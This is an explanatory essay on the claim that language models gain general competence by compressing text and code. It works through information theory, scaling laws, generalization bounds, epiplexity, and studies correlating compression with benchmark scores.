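# Does Compressing Language and Code Make Large Models Generally Competent?

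## What does it mean to say that a language model compresses text and code?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these networks, as are the coding agents that programmers now use. Engineers train the networks to predict text, yet the finished systems also draft contracts, repair software and solve mathematics problems. One explanation comes from information theory, in which predicting text well is mathematically the same as compressing it, or encoding it in fewer bits. Many researchers hold that a network can compress such varied text only by acquiring general abilities, while others hold that it acquires a very large number of narrow ones. The word "compress" has an exact meaning in one part of this argument and a rather loose one in another.

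A token is a piece of text, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one; in source code it may be a bracket, a run of spaces or part of a variable name. A fixed vocabulary lists all the tokens a model can handle. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network processes a corpus that can contain trillions of tokens. At each position, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical parameters (its weights) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody specifies a task beyond this prediction, and the resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly.

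All later training is called post-training. Developers train the model to imitate demonstrations of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning to reward its own successful outputs. The compression argument mainly concerns the base model. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measured compression in 80 models. They used only base models because a compression score does not capture the instruction-following that post-training adds.

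### From probabilities to bits

A code saves space by giving short codewords to common messages and long ones to rare messages. Under Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, an ideal code uses −log2 p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two for 1/4, ten for 1/1,024, and zero if the token is certain.

Suppose two models predict a line of code made up of three tokens, "return", "total" and a semicolon. The first model gives them, in order, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so encoding them takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. The second model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so encoding them takes about 0.32, 1 and 1 bits, or about 2.3 in total. Because the second model predicts the line better, it can store the line in well under half the space.

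Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, can average a fraction of a bit per token, such as 0.32 bits, because it encodes the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the tokens in the vocabulary, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that occurs, divides that share by the model's next set of probabilities, and repeats this to the end of the text. After our three tokens, the first model leaves an interval of width 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, which is 1/64, and the second leaves one of width 0.2. The encoder then writes down a binary fraction that identifies the interval, which takes −log2 of the width, plus less than two bits. That surplus arises only once per message, so it is negligible over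 a whole book. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and recovers each token without error by checking which share contains the number.

Add up −log2 p over a text, divide by the number of tokens, and the result is the loss, the quantity that pretraining drives down. (Researchers often use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats; a nat is about 1.44 bits.) Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, split the expected cost into two parts:

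expected bits = H(source) + D(source‖model)

H is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can compress the text below it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits the encoder uses because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Training can reduce only D, which reaches zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere.

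Conversely, any lossless compressor can be used to predict text. The less a continuation lengthens the compressed file, the higher the probability the compressor implies for it. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, the common file compressor, in this way to continue a Wikipedia passage on the House of Lords. It produced strings of near-random letters. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, continued the same passage with plausible sentences about peers and their titles. Chinchilla is better than gzip at both prediction and compression.

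Loss per token is hard to compare across models because developers cut text into tokens in different ways, and longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters gives bits per character, which can be compared. Tan and colleagues divide by bytes, which is nearly the same for plain English, and express the result as a share of the original eight bits per byte. They used newly published text, in a dataset from July 2026, so that it was unlikely to be in the models' training data. The best compressor in their comparison, Gemma-4-31B, reduced English fiction to 9.2% of its original size, news to 7.5%, Python to 4.2% and C++ to 3.2%. That is 0.73 bits per byte for the fiction and 0.25 for the C++. Code presumably compresses further because it repeats so much, including keywords, indentation and names declared a few lines earlier. A lower figure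 for code therefore doesn't show that a model understands programs better than stories.

### Pictures, speech and the size of the model

Language models can compress data that are not text, which suggests that they are more than stores of facts about words. Delétang and colleagues cut photographs into small greyscale patches and recorded speech into fragments of about 64 milliseconds, then turned the bytes of each into text characters. They fed these to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on web pages, books and code. It compressed the image patches to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, according to the table of results. The abstract of *Language Modeling Is Compression* gives lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%. On either set of figures, Chinchilla beat formats designed for images and audio, since PNG reached 58.5% on the images and FLAC 30.3% on the speech. Random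 data, which nothing can compress, came out at 100.8%.

Their explanation is that the model adapts within each 2,048-byte fragment, using the statistics of the early bytes to predict the later ones without changing its weights. Much smaller networks that they trained only on Wikipedia could not do this. The largest, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. Chinchilla is both larger than these networks and trained on more varied text, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two matters. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues partly answered this by training small networks on far more data, 165 gigabytes. Networks trained on one type of data still failed to beat standard compressors on the others, so more data alone does not seem to be enough at that size.

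The audio result is narrower than it first appeared. Delétang and colleagues had reduced the speech to 8 bits per sample, a quality almost nobody uses to distribute sound. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, repeated the test on music, speech, birdsong and sound effects with Llama 2, a text model from Meta. Llama 2 compressed worse than FLAC on every set except two 8-bit ones, one of spoken digits and one of sound effects. On commercial music at CD quality, FLAC shrank the files by a factor of 1.74 and Llama 2 by 1.26. Networks that the same researchers trained on audio beat FLAC at 16 bits by 18% on average. Training on text therefore helps a model compress sound, but much less than training on audio does.

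A receiver who does not already have Chinchilla cannot decode the compressed file, so a fair measure of compressed size must include the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Delétang and colleagues used it to compress one gigabyte of data, so the total with the model included was about 14,000% of the original size. For every dataset, there is a model size beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save on the data. Smaller models can still reduce the total. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used models of at most 40 megabytes to compress a gigabyte of unfamiliar audio to 49% of its original size with the model included, compared with 54% for FLAC.

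Counting the model's weights as part of the compressed output makes it impractical for storing files, but this matters less for an argument about ability, because the relevant body of data is much larger than a gigabyte. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Even at two bytes a token, that is 2.8 terabytes, and the model's 140 gigabytes are only 5% of it. Researchers can also leave out the weights if the sender and receiver both train the same network from scratch on the data as it arrives. The compressed size then includes only the training script and the accumulated loss. Delétang and colleagues mention this method but judged that it would take too much computation for models of this size.

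### How loss falls with scale

The equivalence by itself gives no reason to expect progress. That comes from a separate finding, that loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted their final losses with a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of training can remove, and it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the penalty for using a finite network, which would fall short of the ideal even with perfect training. B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, because training uses only a sample of the text and adjusts the parameters a limited number of times. The exponents a and b are both around a third, so doubling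 N or D cuts the corresponding penalty by a little over a fifth.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' figures and found that the formula did not fit them with the published constants. The original optimizer had stopped too early, and the exponent for data was rounded too heavily in print. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 1.97 nats, or 2.85 bits, per token for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares this with a smaller model and a larger hypothetical one, at the same 20 tokens per parameter.

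| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.8172 | 0.3572 | 0.3557 | 2.5301 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Training compute grows roughly as 6ND, so going from Chinchilla to the last row takes a hundred times as much computation. The loss drops by about 4%, while the sum of the two penalties, which is the part that training can still remove, drops by 56%. Which percentage matters depends on what the saved bits encode, and the formula doesn't describe that.

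The floor, E, is also poorly known. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. That shift is almost as large as the whole gap between Chinchilla and the supposed ideal. The form of the equation is unsettled too. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that enlarging the model and the data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains added up, which a plain sum cannot represent. The old formula is off by several percent when model and data are badly out of balance. They instead raise the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power. This cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on the largest of their own held-out runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on a second collection of runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the old formula, though it describes the original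 data well, forecasts less accurately the further a new run lies beyond the runs used to fit it.

Despite these disagreements about the curve, larger models do tend to compress better. Tan and colleagues find this trend on fresh text across models from many developers, with the number of parameters accounting for 91.5% of the variation in compression. Their fitted curve levels off at 5.3% of the original size, though newer models may change that limit. As models grow, the compressed size of code falls faster than that of fiction. Model size is still an imperfect proxy for loss. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often train small models far past that ratio because they are cheap to run.

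### The claim in four steps

The argument from compression to general competence can now be laid out so that each link is open to inspection.

1. Scale lowers loss.
2. Lower loss is better compression.
3. Better compression requires the model to capture structure in the data.
4. That structure yields skills that are general.

Step 1 is an empirical regularity with good support, at least over the range that researchers have tried. Step 2 is an identity, as long as we don't count the size of the model. Because it is an identity, no experiment could refute it, and it adds no evidence about what a model can do. The claim that language modeling is compression is as certain as a theorem, which tends to make people more confident in steps 3 and 4, even though researchers dispute those steps.

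The word "structure" in step 3 is too vague. Compressible data must have some structure, since nothing can compress random data, but gzip compresses English by finding repeated strings, without any grammar. A language model could likewise lower its average loss by getting better at recalling names, set phrases and file headers, or by better grasping how arguments and programs work, and the average alone doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show whether the structure is in the weights or in the context. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, describe next-token training as distilling reusable regularities into the weights, but note that a model can also predict from information in the text in front of it. When they pretrained small models on longer and longer stretches of books, with the total number of tokens held fixed, scores on closed-book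 questions rose at first and then fell. They argue that such models come to rely on the context instead of stored knowledge. Some theories hold that good compression should still favour rules over recall, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Step 4 is the inference from structure to skill. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Chinchilla, for example, predicted every part of a large test corpus better than Gopher, its larger predecessor, but scored below Gopher on four of 57 exam subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

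"General" is also ambiguous, and people on both sides of the debate use it to mean three different things. *Breadth* means that the model does many kinds of task, which it can do with a collection of unrelated skills, each learned from a different part of a large corpus. *Transfer* means that what the model learned in one domain improves its work in another, as when practice on code helps with a legal argument. Chinchilla's success with image patches is a case of transfer, and Llama 2's failure with CD-quality music shows one of its limits. *Novelty* means that the skill holds on problems unlike those in training. The news articles that Tan and colleagues collected in July 2026 were new text, but a model trained on millions of news articles has processed many similar ones. A test of novelty needs problems that are out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the training data, and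 with corpora this large it is hard to know what those would be.

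## Why might better compression bring abilities nobody trained for?

The argument that good compression should favour rules over recall comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures data by the length of the computer programs that produce them. A rule is usually shorter than a list of the cases it covers. A learner that must describe its data briefly should therefore learn rules, which can also apply to cases outside the data.

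### Short programs

Copying out a file of a million alternating 0s and 1s takes a million bits, but a program that prints "01" half a million times takes a few hundred. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, so the choice of language matters little for very large files.

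Most files can't be produced by a program much shorter than themselves, because long files far outnumber short programs. A string of random coin flips has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being the output of a program 20 bits shorter. Anyone who finds such a program can be fairly sure the string has a pattern.

Real data mix patterns with accidents. Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle, from 1978, handles the mixture by splitting the description in two and looking for the model that makes the sum smallest:

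total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

The second part is the total loss, as defined earlier. An extra detail in the model is worth including only if it saves more bits in the data than are needed to write it down.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that favors short programs. It considers every program whose output so far matches the data, gives a program of n bits the weight 2^−n, and uses the weights to calculate how probable each continuation is. If the data so far are 2, 4, 6, 8, a program that prints the even numbers might take 100 bits, and one that prints them up to 8 and then prints 47 might take 130. The first has 2^30 times the weight of the second, or about a billion times, so 10 is a far more probable continuation than 47. If some other predictor has a program of k bits, Solomonoff's total loss is at most about k bits higher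 than that predictor's, however long the sequence, because his weighted mixture already includes that predictor.

### Two datasets with one rule

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied these ideas to pretraining in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarizes. When a model learns from labelled examples, he said, low error on enough of them guarantees low error on new examples of the same kind. Pretraining has no such guarantee, because engineers minimize the error in predicting raw text but care about other things, such as the quality of a translation.

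Sutskever answered by imagining two datasets, X and Y, compressed together. A good compressor should need no more bits for the combined file than for the two separately, and any saving must come from structure they share. If X is a web corpus and Y is a task, the saving measures how much X helps with Y.

Suppose, for example, that X is 1,000 parcel numbers and Y is 50 library card numbers, and that every number ends in a check digit computed from its other digits by the same rule. Storing a check digit directly takes log2 10, or about 3.32 bits. Suppose also that writing down the rule takes 200 bits.

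| Data | Bits to store the check digits outright | Bits to write down the rule |
|---|---|---|
| X alone (1,000 numbers) | 3,322 | 200 |
| Y alone (50 numbers) | 166 | 200 |
| X and Y together | 3,488 | 200 |

If we compress the datasets separately, the shortest encoding uses the rule for X and stores the digits outright for Y, which takes 366 bits. Compressing them together takes 200 bits, plus a few to record that the same rule applies to both. There were too few library cards for the rule to save bits on them alone, so a compressor with only those cards could not predict the check digit on the fifty-first. Once it has compressed the parcel numbers, it can predict that digit, although nobody trained it on library cards.

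The example works only if the datasets share a rule and the compressor can find it. If the library used a different rule, the parcel numbers would not help. Sutskever accepted that X may contain no help, but an ideal compressor extracts whatever is there, so its user has nothing to regret. Even with a shared rule, gzip would save little or nothing on the check digits, because it works by matching repeated strings. Sutskever argued that a neural network is a small computer and that training searches through the programs it can run. Larger networks can run more programs, so in his argument they come closer to the ideal compressor.

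He conceded that this still involved a good deal of hand-waving. He also noted that there is a simpler account of what GPT models do, namely that they learn which words tend to follow which on the internet. For a separate test he pointed to iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that predicted images pixel by pixel. As its pixel predictions improved, a simple classifier that used its internal activations got better at naming the objects in the images. Sutskever put the accuracy at 99% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, though on the harder ImageNet the model fell short of the best unsupervised methods of the time. This is real evidence of transfer from prediction to another task, but the task still concerned photographs. (Sutskever himself later voiced doubts about how well such models generalize.)

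### What a short rule guarantees

Compression also has a payoff that we can calculate. In 1987, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved a theorem that they named after Occam's razor. Suppose that a rule has a description of L bits and gets every one of m training examples right, and that the examples come independently from a single source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

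The proof starts with a rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it gets all m examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). At most 2^L rules have descriptions of L bits, so the chance that any such bad rule among them gets all m examples right is at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 6,931 + 4.6, so the error is at most about 0.7%. A lookup table that records a million yes-or-no answers, at one bit each, also fits the sample perfectly, but the bound on its error is 69%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The rule has a useful guarantee only because it is much shorter than the list of answers it reproduces.

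The bound covers only new examples from the same source. Suppose a check digit is the last digit of the sum of the other digits, and the million cards in the sample all begin with 1 because one county issued them. A rule that ignores the first digit and always adds 1 instead will fit every card, and the bound will hold for that county's next card. But the rule will be wrong for every card that begins with 2. Both rules fit the sample equally well, so a preference for shorter rules will favour the wrong one if it is shorter.

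### Bounds for real language models

A language model's description is its weights, and billions of parameters make a long description. For years this left the bounds "vacuous", which means that they promised nothing better than random guessing. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, produced the first useful ones. Since a language model always has some loss, they used a version of the bound that tolerates errors:

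loss on new data ≤ training loss + Δ × √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

P is the model's weight under Solomonoff's scheme, so ln(1/P) grows with the model's compressed size. Δ is the range of possible losses. This range is normally infinite, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero, so the method mixed a small uniform probability into every prediction. It also counted whole documents as the examples, because tokens within a document depend on each other. A corpus has far fewer documents than tokens, so m was small and the method had to compress the models drastically. It gave useful bounds for models of over 800 million parameters, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

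In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), a second team with several of the same members, found a way to count tokens instead. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the team could use ordinary Llama 2 models whose weights had only been rounded to two bits each. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.51 for the 13-billion and 6.39 for the 70-billion, against 14.97 for random guessing. Simple word statistics cannot account for such results. On a smaller corpus, GPT-2 reached a bound of 7.6 bits, while the best model that used a table of counts to predict from only the last few tokens reached 10.5.

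The Llama bounds get worse as the models grow because the amount of data stayed fixed, and the larger models' longer descriptions outweighed their lower training loss. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used the openly documented Pythia models and let the data grow with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter. Their bound tightened with scale. They also estimated from the training curves that the information absorbed by the weights grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so a model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data would hold only about ten times the information. We would expect this if larger models relied increasingly on reusable patterns, though they do not explain why the training curves have this shape.

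Lotfi and colleagues test the difference between rules and memory more directly in a small experiment in the 2024 paper. They trained GPT-2 models on integer sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random, and then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the random sequences much sooner than the structured ones. Memorized material evidently needs more of a network's capacity, as the theory predicts.

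These bounds show that a language model's low loss is not due to memorization alone, but they cover less than the phrase "provably generalize" suggests. The token-level guarantee applies to passages from the training text with a newly sampled next token, not to new passages, let alone new tasks. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the quality of generated text might be more relevant than one on loss.

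### What the ideal leaves out

No computer can run the ideal compressor. To find the shortest program that outputs a file, it would have to try every shorter program, but some of those never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Real training searches only the programs that one network can represent, and it follows a single path through them.

Limits on computation can also make a pattern impossible to find in practice. A cryptographic generator can expand a secret 256-bit key into a million bits of output. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and the key together make a short program that produces it. Yet without the key, no feasible method should predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Sutskever's ideal compressor would shrink the output to about the length of that program, but a neural network could not compress it, and larger networks would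 come no closer to the ideal on such data.

Kolmogorov complexity also counts structure and incidental detail together. A random string has the highest possible complexity but contains nothing to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 99% of the information in one collection of small images is random to a model of modest size, mostly exact pixel values. A compressed file therefore consists mainly of incidental detail, and its size is a poor measure of what the compressor has learned.

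Even a perfect predictor would have no goals. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent described in his 2005 book, uses Solomonoff's weighted programs to predict what each possible sequence of actions would lead to. A separate search then adds up the expected rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. Without the search, AIXI could forecast the results of any action but would have no basis for choosing one. Similarly, a model trained on chess games can predict the move a player would probably make. This may reproduce some of the player's planning, but prediction doesn't provide the measure of what is better that the model would need to find a better move than the player's.

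*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay that the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected because the writer had used AI to polish the text, turns this into a general objection. It argues that a compressor needs something to compress, whereas intelligent people often create something new. One example is forcing, the technique Paul Cohen invented in 1963 to show that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle certain questions. Forcing was a new method, and the essay denies that it summarized anything that already existed. Another example is a crystal, which has a very short description but no intelligence. This example is weak because a crystal is compressible but does not compress any data.

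The essay is more convincing when it points out that theorems about compression take a programming language or a family of models as given. The constant that separates two languages doesn't matter for infinite data but can be decisive for a small sample. In a language with a built-in check-digit function, the rule in our example might take 10 bits instead of 200, and the 50 library cards would be enough to reveal it. Somebody has to choose the representation and, for language models, the corpus too. This is a problem for the slogan that intelligence is compression, but much less of one for the argument about language models, which requires only that training a network to compress a well-chosen corpus should produce general skills.

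### Structure that a limited learner can extract

The essay also claims that compression cannot add structure that the input lacks. For a learner with limited computing power this is doubtful, and the reason is the subject of *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. They start from Rissanen's two-part description but allow only models that run within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the model that minimizes the total:

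length of P* + expected bits to encode the data with P*

The first term is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second is what remains random to a learner with that much time. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity because the best model of them is a one-line program, and the same is true of alternating zeros and ones. Source code that implements an algorithm has a good deal, while a settings file full of random passwords has little. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, as expected if no feasible learner can find its pattern.

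Nobody can search all the programs that meet the time limit, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods measures the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a model's loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4. If the fall takes a thousand tokens, the area is 3,000 bits, and if it takes a million, the area is 3 million. By this estimate, the second model has absorbed a thousand times as much information, although both end at the same loss. Inefficient training would also enlarge the area, so they choose the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total description.

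In one of their experiments, a model learned a procedure that the program generating its data never used. The short program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The model received the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it had to use the entries it had and estimate the others from the symbols so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both, although the program only looked up probabilities. Sutskever had earlier made the same point with a detective novel. The novelist can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a model that predicts the name in the last chapter has to work it out from them.

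Compressing the same material better does not always lead to better transfer. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the board position, and others with the board first. The board-first models compressed the games less well but had higher epiplexity, presumably because they had to work out which moves could have led to the position. After further training, they matched the moves-first models at solving chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The result covers only one game and one pair of formats.

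Web text had the most epiplexity, the amount of structure a model absorbs from data, followed by chess and then images. This may help explain why training on text transfers so widely. Finzi and colleagues stress, however, that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on out-of-distribution tasks, since the absorbed structure may be irrelevant to the task.

### Choosing data by epiplexity

If the structure a model absorbs is what transfers, training on data with more of it should produce more capable models. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies epiplexity to models that learn from their own output, and argues that the useful material is neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. Using epiplexity to steer training is harder. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither existing estimation method provides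 a signal for each batch of data with little compute.

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues worked around this with a method called EpiSelect. It fits a curve to the falling loss on each source of text, predicts how much epiplexity another token from that source would add, and samples more from the sources with the highest predictions.

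They first trained a separate model of 124 million parameters on each of five sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and medical papers. Models trained on sources with higher epiplexity scored better on seven standard tests (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). With only five points, one unusual source could change that correlation a lot. They then compared selection methods on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain text from 30 sources, using ten tests of science, common sense and language. The baselines were ADO, a leading earlier method, and sampling without selection. All the models trained on 15 billion tokens.

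| Parameters | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

At the smaller size, EpiSelect and ADO are level, given that repeated runs differ by a few tenths of a point. At the larger size, EpiSelect leads by half a point. This is encouraging, but some of the tests were too hard for these models. The larger EpiSelect model scored close to chance on both CommonsenseQA (20.3%, with five options per question) and WinoGrande (53.2%, with two). Earlier comparisons of this kind may also be unreliable. Su and colleagues found that on the Pile, an older dataset that researchers often use to test selection methods, training on only the ordinary web pages beat ADO.

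They also rewarded one model for writing text that raised the epiplexity of another model's training data. After training on this text, GPT-2 predicted ordinary English slightly worse, but its average score on a set of language-understanding tasks, measured after further training on each task, rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from a version of GPT-2 trained without this reward raised the average to 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from rewarding epiplexity. Su and colleagues describe the differences between methods as small compared with the variation between runs.

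Their fitted curves are more informative about Sutskever's argument, because they estimate how much training on each source lowers the loss on every other source. Training on a source mostly lowered the loss on that same source. In a few pairs, one source strongly affected the other, often in one direction only, and the remaining pairs showed little effect. Putting 30 kinds of text into one training set did not make most of them useful to one another, though larger models may learn more of what the sources share than networks of this size can.

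## Do models that compress better do better at tasks?

Models that compress better usually score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and the correlation is sometimes very strong. Researchers can check this by measuring both compression and benchmark scores across many models. Theory gives reasons to expect useful structure in a model that compresses well, but we can't use it to predict how well the model will answer questions or write programs. It is harder to establish whether one causes the other, because a developer with more computing power and cleaner data tends to get both better compression and higher scores.

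### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They took 31 public base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, of which 19 were general, nine specialized in code and three in mathematics. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. For each of these three areas, they collected around 100 million characters of matching text (web pages, Python code from GitHub, mathematics papers) and measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode it. All the text dated from June to October 2023, the newest available.

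The models' average scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against average bits per character. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line. It was negative because models that used fewer bits scored higher. On average, a model's score was 3.1 percentage points off the line. The correlations within each area were −0.935 for knowledge, −0.937 for coding and −0.953 for mathematics. The published mathematics scores imply that models scored about 2.5 points higher for each 0.01 fewer bits per character. Models with unusual architectures, such as Jamba, which is only partly a transformer, also lay near the line.

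How well compression predicts a model's scores depends heavily on the text being compressed. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. Even a slight mismatch weakened the correlation. Scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, correlated at −0.890 with the compression of web pages and at −0.930 with that of textbooks. When models solved school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted the scores better than either did alone. These results show that a model that compresses one kind of text well tends to do well at tasks of that kind. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, and it could be true even if models had only a collection of separate skills.

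Huang and colleagues also left three models out of the mathematics fit. To detect models that had trained on the benchmarks, they measured how well each model predicted the least predictable tokens in each test problem. A model that predicts even those tokens well has probably seen the problem before. This check flagged Alibaba's three Qwen models on two mathematics benchmarks, and they also scored well above the line. Restoring them to the published data changes the correlation from −0.95 to about −0.89, so it is strong even with them included. The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored above the line in coding. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had trained on private data resembling the tests, but could not check and kept them in.

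The high correlations also depend on comparing weak models with strong ones. In the published knowledge scores, the correlation is about −0.81 among the seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone does not explain the pattern. Among the six largest models, it is only about −0.31. Six or seven points can't settle much, but compression evidently separated strong models from weak ones better than it ranked the strong ones. The test left out chatbots, inputs longer than 1,900 tokens, and models too weak to score above the noise.

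This study did not test whether changing a model's compression changes its scores. More parameters, more training and better data could each improve both compression and scores.

### A line or a curve

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested newer code models on the same three Python benchmarks and found that the earlier linear relationship between compression and scores no longer held, with no clear correlation between the two. The researchers attributed this to the benchmarks, which covered one language and mostly one task, and to the training data, because some developers now include examples of instructions and answers in pretraining, which raises scores.

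They therefore put together a broader set of tests that included program repair, explaining code, predicting what code does and writing database queries, in several languages. They also gave every model a short extra round of training on at most 4,995 examples, meant only to teach the expected answer format. On one test, StarCoder2-3B returned 136 empty answers before this training and one after it. They measured compression on code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024.

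On this suite, bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. In other words, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. Suppose the score doubles whenever a model saves 0.1 bits per character:

| Bits per character | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 80% |

A straight line between the ends of this table would predict 45% at 0.35 bits, where the curve gives 28%. But if all the models in a study lie between 0.30 and 0.26 bits, the line and the curve differ by at most half a point, which is less than the effect of rewording a prompt. Xuyang and colleagues think that Huang and colleagues saw a short stretch of such a curve. Taking logarithms of the 28 coding scores that Huang and colleagues published barely changes the correlation, from −0.937 to about −0.94, so those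 scores are consistent with either a line or a curve.

The evidence for a logarithmic relationship is weaker than the figure of −0.956 suggests. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing fits, and they changed the models, the tests and the preparation together. They report an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one, but these are in different units, because the first is an error in the logarithm of a score and the second is an error in the score itself. The fits were also clearly worse for individual tasks, and poor for database queries. On one multilingual benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family because it was better at C and C++.

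### One task at a time

Averages hide uneven results across tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed an earlier collection of results on 46 tasks to see how often a simple formula related a model's loss to its score. The formula fitted closely for 18 tasks, or 39%. As loss fell on the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend.

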